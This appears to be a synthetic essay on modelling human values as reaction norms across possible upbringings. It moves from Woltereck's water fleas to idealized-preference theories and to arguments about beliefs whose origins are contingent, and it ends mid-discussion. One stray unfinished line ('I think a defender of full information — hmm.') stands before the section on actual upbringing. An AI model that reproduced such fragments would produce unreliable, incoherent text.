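# Values as reaction norms: defining a person's preferences across possible upbringings

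## What a reaction norm is and how values could have one

A reaction norm is the pattern of traits that one genotype (an organism's inherited genetic make-up) produces across a range of environments. Biologists have used the term since 1909, mostly for bodily traits such as height or shape, but it can also describe human values. A person who had grown up in another family, country or decade would probably care about somewhat different things today. One way to model this is to treat a person's values as a mapping from each possible upbringing to the values the person would have developed in it. "Upbringing" here means everything in the developmental environment that shapes values, including family, peers, schooling, culture, physical security and chance events.

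The model is mainly relevant to ethics. Many philosophers define what is good for a person as what that person would want with better information or after more reflection, and any such definition has to start from someone who already has an upbringing. "Values as reaction norms" is a way of connecting developmental biology, moral psychology and theories of well-being, where related questions come up under different names. It is not an established school and has no founding text.

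*Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* explains the term "reaction norm" as the "standard pattern of the response curve". "Norm" here is purely descriptive, not a standard that an organism ought to meet, and it has the same sense when applied to values.

### Woltereck's water fleas

The German zoologist Richard Woltereck coined the term "reaction norm" (*Reaktionsnorm*) after experiments on water fleas at a research station in Lunz, Austria. According to Peirson's *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, Woltereck wanted to challenge saltationism, the view that evolution proceeds in leaps. Some people found support for that view in the work of the botanist Wilhelm Johannsen, who had bred "pure lines" of beans and barley, each descended from a single self-fertilized plant, and had argued that selection could only sort among fixed hereditary types.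 Johannsen also introduced the distinction between an organism's genotype and its phenotype, the traits it actually develops.

Water fleas suited Woltereck because the females can reproduce without mating, which made it possible to raise many animals of the same genotype under different conditions. In summer, many water fleas grow a crest, or "helmet", that makes the head taller. Woltereck kept temperature, light and water the same across cultures, varied the amount of algae they were fed, and measured head height as a proportion of shell length. For each genotype, Woltereck plotted the average proportion against the amount of food and called the resulting line a phenotypic curve. Food mattered more than warmth. Animals with little to eat kept low heads even at 30 °C, while well-fed animals could grow taller ones at 6 to 10 °C.

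The lines had different shapes for different genotypes. Brehm (1910), reviewing Woltereck's *Weitere experimentelle Untersuchungen über Artveränderung*, describes three local forms of one species that even a practised observer could hardly tell apart on minimal food. With more food, one of them grew no appreciably larger helmet, while another already had a much larger one on a medium diet. Woltereck found something similar in the tendency to reproduce sexually, measured by the share of males and resting eggs. Three genotypes differed only on a medium diet, where one was at 100 percent and another at 75. All three were fully sexual when underfed and mostly asexual when overfed.

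Woltereck used *Reaktionsnorm* for the full set of such curves. In the 1920s, biologists began to call each individual curve a norm of reaction, and most still do (Crews, Weisberg and Sarkar, 2015, *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research*).

### How to read the graph

A reaction-norm graph has the environment on the horizontal axis, the trait on the vertical axis and one line per genotype. A flat line means the trait is the same in every environment shown. Biologists call it canalization when development resists disturbance in this way. A sloped line means the trait varies with the environment. This is plasticity, which *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (2022) describes as the ability of organisms with one genotype "to produce distinct, but repeatable, phenotypes". *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* (2021) treats plasticity and canalization,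 often seen as rivals, as features of one norm, which may be steep for one trait and nearly flat for another.

When a graph shows two or more genotypes, parallel lines mean that a change of environment shifts them all by the same amount. Brehm reports an example in water fleas, where the curve for a rare mutant with a lengthened beak ran parallel to that of its parent stock. Crossing lines mean that the genotypes' ranking depends on the environment. Botanists once took three cuttings from each of seven yarrow plants and planted them at low, medium and high altitude. The best growers at the low and high sites did poorly at the middle one, and no plant was tallest everywhere, so we can only say which plant is tallest at a given altitude.

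When two reaction norms cross, the ranking of the genotypes reverses, and it reverses on every scale that keeps larger numbers larger. Lines that merely fail to be parallel may become parallel on a different scale. Suppose one genotype measures 2 on poor food and 4 on rich food, and another measures 4 and 8. The gap between them grows from 2 to 4, so the lines are not parallel, but they are parallel on a logarithmic scale because both genotypes double. This matters for values, which have no natural unit of measurement.

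The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who brought the concept from Soviet biology to the United States, held that an organism inherits "a definite norm of reaction to environmental stimuli" rather than a particular bodily character. Crews and colleagues retell one of his examples, a fruit-fly mutation that makes the stripes on the abdomen degenerate. The flies passed on the same norm in every generation, but the defect stayed hidden while they ate dry food and reappeared when their offspring got moist food. *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction* records that Johannsen also accepted that genotype and reaction norm were equivalent.

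Each point on a reaction norm is what a genotype does in one environment, and nothing in the graph marks any point as the real one. This differs from an older view of development. The biologists Levins and Lewontin point out in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* that "development" originally meant the unrolling of a predetermined pattern, as it still does in photography. In theories of that kind, the outside world only sets the process going. Applied to values, this would mean that each person starts with one true set, like the image on an exposed film, which a good upbringing brings out and a bad one spoils.

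### From head height to values

Let g stand for a person's genotype and e for an upbringing. The value mapping f gives the values f(g, e) that a person with genotype g would have after upbringing e. Hold g fixed, let e range over the possible upbringings, and the result, written f(g, ·), is that person's reaction norm for values. Two water fleas from one line in one jar still differ a little, which is why Woltereck plotted averages, and two children with the same genes and much the same home would differ too. Counting chance events as part of e takes care of this. (The alternative is to let f return a spread of probabilities, which is more realistic and more cumbersome.)

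R stands for idealization, a procedure that corrects a person's values, for example by adding information or time to reflect. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on a procedure of this sort. Under CEV, an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. R(f(g, e)) is then what a person would value after growing up in e and going through R. Because R is applied to values that upbringing has already shaped, it may or may not remove the influence of that upbringing. If R(f(g, e)) is the same for every e, idealized values converge, and they don't depend on which upbringing one starts from. If it varies with e, anyone who defines a person's good by idealized values has to say which e to use.

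In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a person gives group cohesion a weight between 0 and 1 relative to individual freedom. At 0 only freedom counts, and at 1 only cohesion does. The person supports a certain restrictive law if the weight is above 0.5.

| Upbringing e | Weight on cohesion, f(g, e) | Backs the restrictive law? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.2 | No |
| Threatened | 0.6 | Yes |
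| Indoctrinating | 0.9 | Yes |

This is a reaction norm with three points and no line through them. Biology has a precedent for this form. Peirson mentions a 1985 model by Sara Via and Russell Lande that treats a norm as a set of separate states, each expressed in its own environment. The form fits upbringings fairly well, since they differ in too many ways to lie along one axis. Two people's norms can still cross without an axis, because crossing only requires their ranking to reverse from one upbringing to another. Suppose a second invented person would have a weight of 0.4 after any of the three upbringings, which makes their norm flat where the first person's is steep. The second person would be more group-minded if both had secure childhoods, and the first would be if both had threatened ones.

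*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), a paper on how an AI system might learn what people value, summarizes three hypotheses from the moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt about how the environment e could affect a person's values, f(g, e). Children may start out able to develop many kinds of moral intuition and lose the ones their culture neglects, much as they lose the ability to hear distinctions between speech sounds that their native language doesn't use. They may also absorb ideas from daily practice. In Orissa, India, for example, rules of purity govern who may enter which part of a temple, and a child who has followed such rules for years may later find the idea of sacredness self-evident. Finally, children learn from their peers, perhaps with the most lasting effect between the ages of 9 and 15. These hypotheses make it plausible that values vary with the environment,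 so that their reaction norm slopes, but they don't establish how steep the slope is.

### Three things "your values" could name

Suppose the person in the table actually had the secure upbringing. In ordinary speech, "your values" means the output for the upbringing you had, which here is 0.2, so the person opposes the law.

The phrase could also refer to the mapping itself, the whole table. The mapping holds more information than any of its outputs, but it doesn't give a position on the law until somebody specifies an upbringing. Identical twins have essentially the same genotype and therefore the same mapping. Many people will find it odd that, on this usage, the twins would have the same values even if one had grown up to campaign for the law and the other against it.

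"Your values" could instead mean a summary of the outputs, such as their average. With equal weights, the average is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.57, which is above the threshold for favouring the law, even though the actual person opposes it. If the secure upbringing gets half of the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the average drops to 0.475, which is below the threshold. The result depends on the weights, which are not part of f.

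Some apparent disputes about human nature come from confusing these senses. Someone who says "people's values depend on their culture" is talking about outputs, while someone who says "people everywhere are basically alike" may be talking about mappings. Both could be right, just as two water fleas with the same genotype can have very different heads.

### Changes of mind and changes of circumstance

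A reaction norm compares alternative histories, which are easily confused with changes within a single history. Someone who grows up secure, opposes the law at thirty and supports it at fifty has changed within one life. The norm describes what the same genotype would have valued if the first twenty years had gone differently. The boundary is soft. Even in the water fleas, the helmet could grow or shrink from one moult to the next, well into adulthood, and *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* stresses that environments shape an organism throughout its development. A workable convention is that e runs up to early adulthood, and any later change is either an ordinary change of mind or, if it follows an approved procedure, part of R.

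Behaviour can also vary with circumstances while values stay the same. A person who gives cohesion a weight of 0.2 might accept a curfew during an invasion and, with the same priorities, march against it in peacetime. Sotala describes a simpler case in rats, which normally dislike intensely salty tastes but come to want and like them when short of salt. Here it is better to describe the rat as having a want that depends on its bodily state than to say its values changed. A single upbringing produced that dependence, which is part of the output f(g, e). A rough test is to restore the original circumstances and see whether the difference disappears. The rat dislikes the taste again once it has enough salt. If a person from a threatened childhood still gives cohesion a weight of 0.6 after decades of safety, the difference probably comes from upbringing.

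### Where the analogy strains

Unlike a water flea, whose helmet has causes but no reasons, people have reasons for their values, or think they do, and f leaves these out. Sotala makes a similar complaint about the standard economic notion of preference, which records what someone chooses but not why. For example, American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. When aircraft arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. To judge whether the change betrayed the old preference for unlimited ownership, an observer would have to know why people wanted to own land. Those reasons show that the change did owners little harm.

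The value mapping has the same limitation. It gives 0.6 after a threatened childhood whether the person learned something true about how groups survive or is merely still afraid. A defender of the model can reply that f should return a whole outlook, with its beliefs and reasons, and that R then sorts the good reasons from the bad. That answers much of the objection, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that some values are simply correct. To them, defining values as a mapping from upbringings is like defining 7 times 8 as a mapping from schools to the answers they would teach.

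Appealing to biological function does not help here. Reaction norms may have evolved because the responses were useful, but *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* notes that they are useful only in a limited range of environments. Even within that range, a response that helped ancestors survive may be a poor guide to what anyone should value.

The second difficulty is that people partly choose their own surroundings, whereas Woltereck decided how much algae went into each jar. A bold child looks for danger, a bookish child goes to the library, and parents treat the two differently. The person in the table might join a sect at fifteen because they like close-knit groups, and the sect might then indoctrinate them. In that case e depends partly on g and on the values formed so far, so it can't be varied while everything else is held fixed. One fix is to let e cover only what the person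 had no hand in, such as the family, place and decade of birth, and let f cover the rest, including the person's choices. But e then omits friends, reading and much else that people ordinarily count as upbringing.

The last and perhaps worst difficulty is practical, because nobody can be raised twice. Crews and colleagues observe that norms are particularly easy to construct for organisms that reproduce asexually, because an experimenter can make many individuals with one genotype. Even so, Woltereck reckoned that an approximate norm for head height alone would take nine curves and twenty-seven separate cultures. A human genotype normally has only one history, or two in the case of identical twins, who often grow up in the same house. Population figures such as heritability do not give any single person's reaction norm. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that goes with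 genetic differences within one population and its range of environments.

So nearly all of f(g, ·) is counterfactual, and the evidence for it comes from other people, who differ in g as well as in e. It is still meaningful, since hardly anyone doubts that a French child who had grown up in Finland from birth would speak Finnish. How much weight that child would give to group cohesion is much harder to estimate, and the estimate becomes less reliable the more the imagined upbringing differs from any that people have actually had.

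### Four views on which upbringings count

Someone who accepts the model could still define a person's values in four ways. The actual-upbringing view is that a person's values are only those that their real history produced, perhaps idealized. The conditional-rule view is that people share the mapping itself, and that "human values" should refer to that mapping. The legitimate-upbringing view is that only values that would arise from an acceptable set of upbringings have authority, so the 0.9 that comes from indoctrination would presumably be excluded. The combination view is that a person's values are a combination of what that person would value under many possible upbringings.

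## Idealized-preference theories and the upbringing they assume

Whether anyone has to choose among these four views depends on what the idealizing procedure R does to the values it starts from. Philosophers have proposed several versions of R. Each keeps part of a person's upbringing and alters another part, though its inventors seldom describe it that way.

### Why philosophers idealize

According to the simplest desire theory of well-being, whatever a person wants is good for them. This fails when the person is wrong about what they want. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), crazy88 (a pseudonymous contributor to the web forum LessWrong) and Luke Muehlhauser give the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. The natural repair is to define the person's good as what they would want if they knew what was in the glass.

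Henry Sidgwick considered a definition along these lines in 1874, and John Rawls and John Harsanyi later offered their own. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds the theory one condition at a time. The person must know about the alternatives as well as the thing they want, and must be clever enough to take in all the facts. To choose between two films, they also need to know what effect each would have on them, which requires seeing both. They must be instrumentally rational too, meaning good at choosing means to their ends. The theory then defines a person's good as what they would want after experiencing every life open to them, with the intelligence to learn from the experience.

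Every added condition makes the ideal person less like the real one. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little schooling whose idealized self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. That self's wish to prove another theorem has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer. In the reaction-norm model, education is part of e, so the procedure for correcting the labourer's beliefs has also given the idealized labourer a different upbringing.

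### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt's version of R, which he called cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), drew on the learning psychology of its time. A person vividly and repeatedly brings to mind the facts relevant to one of their desires, at moments when those facts bear on it, without praise, threats or appeals to authority. The desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would fade.

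Brandt paid more attention to childhood than most later writers did. Brandt's list of sources of mistaken desires includes cultures that pass on wants their members would not have acquired from experience, and early deprivation, which can make a want much stronger than it would otherwise be. Someone who grew up hungry, for example, might still hoard money at fifty. On Brandt's definition, the urge is irrational if it would weaken after enough vivid thoughts about having thirty years of grocery money in the bank. If it would not weaken, it is rational, even though childhood hunger fully explains it.

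Cognitive psychotherapy therefore holds the entire childhood fixed and changes only those of its effects that facts can change. For the person whose threatened upbringing led to a weight of 0.6 on group cohesion, it might lower the weight to 0.3 or leave it unchanged. How much of an upbringing's effect R removes depends on how deep the conditioning goes.

Which desires count as irrational also depends on how much weakening under reflection is enough, and somebody has to decide that because the facts don't settle it. Almost any learned desire, such as a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother, might weaken a little if a person dwelt long enough on the difference between the situation in which they learned it and their present one. If any weakening at all made a desire irrational, hardly any learned desire would be rational.

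The available facts vary with the period. Brandt limited the relevant information roughly to what the science of the person's own day could support. Don Loeb (1995), quoted by the pseudonymous writer Gwern in *Against utilitarianism*, thought this limit would make a person's good implausibly relative. Two people with the same desires, one in 1850 and one today, would go through cognitive psychotherapy with different facts and might end up wanting different things.

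Adrian Piper adds in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that the procedure has values built into it, since it ranks analysis and self-scrutiny above intuition and spontaneous self-expression. Piper doesn't count this against Brandt, because rational dialogue requires these values. But a child raised to examine their feelings will find Brandt's R much more natural than a child raised to trust them.

### Railton's adviser

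Peter Railton took another route in essays from 1986, collected in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). Railton compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet. Both reactions depend on the person's constitution, what the thing is like and the circumstances in which the person encounters it. Upbringing affects these reactions by shaping the person's constitution. Such reactions may rest on ignorance or confusion, so Railton imagines a version of the person who is fully and vividly informed and makes no mistakes in reasoning.

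Railton has the improved person consider the actual person's situation and advise them. Someone's good is "what he would want himself to want" from that standpoint. This can differ from what the improved person wants for themselves. As crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out, a fully informed person has no desire to look up the times of a film, because they already know them. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is dehydrated and doesn't know it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version, wants Lonnie to want clear fluids.

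Lonnie's craving for milk and his homesickness presumably both come from his upbringing. Lonnie-Plus takes both as facts about Lonnie and overrules only the craving. In general, Railton's procedure gives the adviser more knowledge than any childhood could supply, but leaves the upbringing of the person being advised unchanged.

This works well as long as both of them want Lonnie to feel better. Shemmer objects that when their aims differ, the adviser needs some standard for moving from "what I want for myself" to "what I want for the person I used to be", and Railton doesn't provide one. An adviser who wants leisure for themselves and hard work for their actual self may just be perverse. Requiring good will would help, but good will towards someone means wanting what is good for them, which is what the theory is trying to define. Shemmer instead requires the adviser to be able, at least in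 principle, to justify the advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Upbringing may still affect the result, because a child of missionaries and a child of union organizers will probably have good reason to trust different people.

### When living a life changes the judge

Shemmer also imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion while becoming fully informed. The information permits the conversion without requiring it, so the same process could equally have produced an adviser who stayed secular. In 1988, J. David Velleman noticed a smaller version of the problem in Brandt's theory. A person can learn the same fact from a statistic, a photograph or a story. Each may move the person differently, and none of them is the correct way to be vividly informed.

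Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, applied the problem to whole lives and concluded that the approach is unworkable. Sobel argued that some lives can only be judged by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. One of Sobel's examples is growing up Amish with little knowledge of other ways to live. An adviser who has already spent forty years as a stockbroker can't find out what that is like, only what it is like to be a former stockbroker among the Amish.

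Sobel considers giving the adviser amnesia between lives and restoring all the memories at the end. But remembering a life later may be very different from living it. An adviser who remembers every life has a history that no human has ever had, and the process might drive them mad. After living so many better lives, they might also decide that the actual person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati held that there is no independent perspective from which to compare very different lives. She also doubted that the adviser's wishes must matter to the person they concern. A woman who learns that a fully informed version of herself wants something for her may reply that this version is "not really her".

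In the reaction-norm model, let h stand for the experiences that R adds. If R works by making the person live through h, then R(f(g, e)) is f(g, e + h), where e + h means upbringing e followed by h. By convention, an upbringing ends in early adulthood, so h counts as part of R, but it affects the person as an upbringing does. R therefore continues the person's development, although it was supposed to correct the output of that development.

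In a toy calculation, the order in which a person lives through two lives can decide whether they support the restrictive law. Suppose that each life moves their weight on group cohesion halfway towards the weight it favours, which is 1 for life in a close-knit village and 0 for life alone in a big city. The person with the secure upbringing starts at 0.2 and supports the law if the weight ends up above 0.5. If they live the city life first, their weight falls to 0.1 and then rises to 0.55 in the village, so they support the law. If they live the village life first, it rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3 in the city, so they do not support it.

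| Starting point | City, then village | Village, then city |
|---|---|---|
| Secure upbringing, 0.2 | 0.55, backs the law | 0.3, opposes it |
| Indoctrinating upbringing, 0.9 | 0.725, backs the law | 0.475, opposes it |

The two starting points are 0.7 apart and the end points in each column are only 0.175 apart, so this R removes three quarters of the difference that upbringing made. But the verdict on the law now depends entirely on which life came last. Anyone who wanted more agreement could get it by adding more lives, and would decide what people agreed on by choosing the order. Even if idealized values do converge, then, one has to ask whether R found the agreement or produced it. (Real people may of course not change in anything like this way.)

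The best reply is that someone can judge a life without living it. A person can know that heroin would make them want more heroin without treating that future craving as a reason to start. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation that Gwern summarizes, similarly argues that an idealized judge can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person who leads it. The judgment also doesn't need to be perfect. Stephen Campbell, also in 2006, compares lives in pairs and accepts a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Gwern thinks that Sobel's argument depends on requiring a judge who never errs, and that no ethical theory could meet this requirement.

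I think a defender of full information — hmm.

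## The view that only a person's actual upbringing counts

Railton's adviser accepts Lonnie's homesickness as a fact about Lonnie, and CEV starts from people as they are now. Neither procedure takes into account who a person would have been with a different upbringing. Holders of the actual-upbringing view think this is right. They take a person's values to be R(f(g, e*)), where e* is the upbringing the person actually had. R may correct a great deal, but they apply it only to the person who exists, because the rest of the reaction norm describes lives that nobody led.

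Suppose a woman grew up in a fishing village, loves its dialect and hymns, and is spending her fifties restoring a boat with her brother. If a family in Singapore had adopted her at birth, she would have loved different things and had a different brother. Learning that her Singaporean self would find the boat boring gives her no reason to spend less time on it. The preferences she would have had in Singapore concern a life that never happened, and nobody will be disappointed if they go unmet.

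Under this view, a person can still be dissatisfied with their childhood. Someone who grew up without music may wish they had learned to love it early, and may take lessons at sixty. That wish counts because it is one of their actual values.

### Affirming the past

R. Jay Wallace explains part of the view's appeal in *The View from Here* (2013), a book about regret. He discusses Derek Parfit's case of a girl who decides to have a child at fourteen. She should have waited, since she could have given a later child a better start. Years afterwards she loves her child and can't sincerely wish that she had waited, because then this child would not exist. Wallace generalizes that anyone who affirms something unconditionally is committed to affirming whatever it could not have existed without. So the woman in the village can't be wholeheartedly glad of the life she shares with her brother and also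 wish that the family in Singapore had taken her.

Wallace does not conclude that the past was justified. The girl can be glad of the result and still admit that her decision was a mistake. Wallace finds the pattern troubling because people whose most valued projects depend on an unjust distribution of wealth seem committed to affirming the injustice as well.

In the reaction-norm model, a person would affirm her upbringing at every point on the norm. The Singaporean would have loved her own family and affirmed the adoption that led to it. Affirmation therefore shows only that people tend to endorse whichever upbringing they had, not that e* was better than the others. Holders of the view can accept this and still count only the actual upbringing. "Here" likewise refers to a different place for every speaker, but nobody infers that they live at the average of all the places where they might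 have said it.

### Whether she would have been the same person

The woman in Singapore would have been the same person in the sense of numerical identity, the relation each thing has only to itself. According to a common view that goes back to Saul Kripke, a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm, but almost everything later could have gone differently, including which family took the baby home.

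Identical twins have the same genotype but are two people, so sharing a genotype is not enough for numerical identity. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen 2014) quotes an example from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen about twin sisters who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each realizes that she would almost certainly have had the other's religion if she had grown up in the other's home, and she can accept this without thinking that she would have been her sister.

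Shared character is different from numerical identity, and it comes in degrees. The woman in the village and the woman in Singapore might both have a quick temper and a good ear, but share nothing else that either would call important. People who say "that wouldn't have been me" usually mean that they would have had a different character, which can be true even if they would have been numerically the same person.

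Numerical identity does not oblige the woman in the village to satisfy the Singaporean's preferences, because the Singaporean will never exist. The same is true of any other kind of identity. By contrast, the woman has good reason to save money now for herself at seventy, when she will be numerically the same person, perhaps with different values, because she will exist then and will be cold if she can't pay for heating.

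That answers a critic who thinks the woman has an obligation to the person she would have been, but not one who treats that person's opinions as evidence. In the cases that worry Mogensen, "I, or someone otherwise like myself" would have believed the opposite, so the other believer need not be the same person. If equally careful people from another background reach the opposite conclusion, a person has some reason to question their own, whether or not they could have been one of those people.

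### Cohen at Oxford

In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those from Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. As Vavova (2016) recounts in *Irrelevant Influences*, Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford. He found this "disturbing", since studying at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

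Cohen's politics raised the same problem. He grew up in a communist home and became an uncompromising egalitarian. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he imagined an identical twin who had grown up in a politically moderate family and learned to tolerate some inequality. He thought this imaginary twin should bother him as much as a real one would.

Cohen turned this worry into a formal argument that holding on to such beliefs is irrational, which Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, rejects as fallacious. A version for values, with Vavova's main refinement built into the fourth premise, runs as follows:

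1. A person holds value A, and would have held value B instead after another upbringing.
2. A and B conflict, and at most one of them is correct.
3. Whatever determined which upbringing the person had has no bearing on which value is correct.
4. Leaving aside A and the arguments for it, the person has good reason to think that the other upbringing would have been an equally good guide.
5. Anyone in that position has reason to think that the mistake may be theirs, and should hold the value less firmly.
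6. The person should therefore hold A less firmly.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't give B any authority. For example, Cohen could come to doubt the analytic/synthetic distinction without adopting the view of it held at Harvard.

### When contingency is evidence of error

People who say "you only think that because of how you grew up" usually rely on premises 1 and 3 alone, which are true of many beliefs, including good ones. But a cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. An upbringing can do the same. For example, a nurse's child may care about pain relief because they have met people in pain.

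White also doubts that imaginary opponents matter. Somebody could always disagree with Cohen, whether he is right or wrong, so that possibility isn't evidence either way. Actual disagreement does count against him, because it is more likely if his arguments are weak. White thinks the disagreement of intelligent, well-informed philosophers should bother Cohen, and that the story about Oxford adds nothing to it.

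Mogensen agrees that disagreement causes the problem but defends Cohen's use of an imaginary twin. The defence starts from David Christensen's example of eighteen people splitting a restaurant bill. One of them, who is ordinarily good at sums, works out a share of $43. The other seventeen are experts at mental arithmetic and all get $45, so the first diner should doubt the $43. Mogensen then supposes that the diner foresees the experts' answer and uses a mind-changing ray gun to make them agree on $43 before they can reach $45. Nobody disagrees now, but the diner has no more reason for confidence than before. A disagreement prevented only by something irrelevant to the sum counts as much as one that happened. Cohen's lack of a twin is likewise irrelevant to whether equality matters.

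This distinguishes what someone *would* have concluded from what they merely *could* have concluded. It also makes the argument depend heavily on premise 1. Cohen never went to Harvard, and he inferred what he would have believed there from what other people came to believe. The inference is much weaker for whole upbringings, because children who grow up in different homes usually also have different genes.

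Mogensen, who also defends this position in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2016), still thinks upbringing matters because it can explain why two people disagree. If a father thinks his daughter plays the violin well and another listener thinks she is mediocre, the listener can discount the father's opinion if bias explains it. Someone who learns that a disagreement comes only from where two people grew up can't discount the other person's opinion for reasons like this. Cohen, for example, can't dismiss the Harvard philosophers as careless or unfamiliar with the arguments.

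Vavova asks whether a person has good reason, independent of the belief in question, to think they are mistaken. Disagreement is only one sign of error among several. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but their shared belief would be no more trustworthy. In one of her examples, volunteers watch a video, read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. They then learn by email that, for half of them, the video contained subliminal cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way. A volunteer who replies "pet therapy does work, so luckily I wasn't in that half" is assuming what is in doubt. The experimenter might have been primed too, but has no evidence of it and needn't worry.

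By this test, Cohen's case depends on premise 4. He considered the two universities equally good at training philosophers, even after he had his degree. If they are equally good and their students reach opposite conclusions, something is misleading at least one group, and Cohen has no independent grounds for thinking it is the other one. Vavova also describes a variant in which Cohen would not need to worry. If Quine had been magnetic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a bore, Cohen could reasonably suspect that Harvard's students were more likely to have followed their teacher instead of the arguments. He could even have learned about the influence of charismatic teachers in an Oxford psychology class, since that class was not the part of his education in doubt.

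People can therefore use what they learned in one upbringing to assess another. The invented person's secure childhood led them to oppose a restrictive law, but they would have supported it after an indoctrinating or threatened childhood. They have ample reasons to distrust indoctrination, and those reasons have nothing to do with this law. That indoctrination would have changed their mind therefore shows only that their view depended on their upbringing. The threatened childhood is harder to assess because it might have taught them something true as well as made them afraid. If they have good reason to think that secure and threatened childhoods prepare people equally well to judge the law, they should become less sure of their opposition to it.

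A person may have no idea which childhood is the better preparation. In that case, Vavova's principle doesn't require them to lower their confidence. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people must lower their confidence whenever they lack independent proof of their own reliability, because it leads to scepticism about nearly everything. In practice, however, it is hard to distinguish judging two childhoods equally good from having no idea which is better. Cohen had a fairly clear idea of what the two universities were for and how well they did it, but few people could make a similar comparison between two childhoods.

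The argument has even less force against a person's most basic values. Vavova imagines a Cohen whose every other belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left to judge with, so the principle doesn't require him to revise it. Basic values may be in a similar position, since nobody can judge whether a childhood prepared someone to know what matters without some idea of what matters. A position on inequality is easier to set aside and examine than the conviction that suffering is bad. Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, reports that philosophers still disagree about what contingent origins show.

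### If there is nothing to be wrong about

Vavova's verdict on Cohen depends on there being a fact about the analytic/synthetic distinction that one university could get wrong. Premise 2 requires there to be such facts about values too, which many philosophers would deny. Consider someone from northern Sweden who loves fermented herring and knows that, if they had grown up in Seville, they would find the smell unbearable. This gives them no reason to enjoy herring any less, because there is no correct opinion of herring that people in Seville might have reached and people in Sweden missed. If all values are like this, the argument fails at premise 2.

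Moral convictions seem different from tastes, even if there are no independent moral truths. The herring lover would agree that if they had hated herring, they would have had no reason to eat it. But someone who opposes slavery thinks that if they had grown up approving of it, they would have been wrong to approve of it. They also want other people not to keep slaves, whereas the herring lover can enjoy herring whatever other people eat.

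This makes moral disagreement harder to dismiss, but the person can quickly answer that, by the standards they actually have, their other self is mistaken. Ronald Dworkin, who did believe in moral truth, thought that a person with good reasons for a belief could "count it as a piece of luck" that their upbringing had inclined them towards it. Vavova thinks this is absurd, because someone who learned that a hypnotist had made them believe Portland was the capital of Maine could dismiss the discovery in the same way. That is a good objection when a belief can be checked against an independent source, such as an atlas. If there is no independent truth about values, it is much less clear in what sense a value instilled by a hypnotist would be mistaken.

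A person can still make mistakes by their own standards. Vavova counts incoherence as a form of error, and Miriam Schoenfield thinks Cohen should really worry that Oxford led him to reason in ways that conflict with his other beliefs and standards. Someone who values fairness might notice that they have always excused their family's tax evasion because everyone at home did. They would have found a mistake without relying on moral truth. This hardly threatens the actual-upbringing view, because R can correct the mistake without consulting any other upbringing.

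The view is therefore easiest to defend for personal loves and projects. The woman in the village doesn't think that people in Singapore ought to restore boats, so their indifference to boats is no evidence against her. The view is harder to defend for convictions that people want to impose on one another, at least if those convictions can be true or false.

### The successfully indoctrinated adult

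In *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) imagine Ernest, a minister in 1880s New York who preaches a sermon against votes for women. A radical aunt once got him interested in a feminist book, but he lost interest after his seminary teachers rebuked him. After the sermon, his aunt tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because of how he grew up.

DiPaolo and Simpson think a remark like this can point out contingency or disagreement, but can also raise the suspicion that other people manipulated Ernest into the belief by bypassing his capacity to resist it. They argue that indoctrination in practice produces more false beliefs than true ones, and that everyone should agree. For example, a Christian who thinks most indoctrination leads to other religions or to atheism must also think it mostly leads to falsehood. So anyone who discovers that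 they acquired a belief through indoctrination should hold it less firmly, much as they would stop trusting a headline once they learned it came from a satirical newspaper.

Ernest is unlikely to get that far. If he hears that thoughtful people disagree with him, he will find them less credible, perhaps because his teachers trained him to. If someone asks him to check his reasoning against his own standards, he will feel that he already has. DiPaolo and Simpson point out that such advice is of little use to someone whose indoctrination damaged his ability to follow it.

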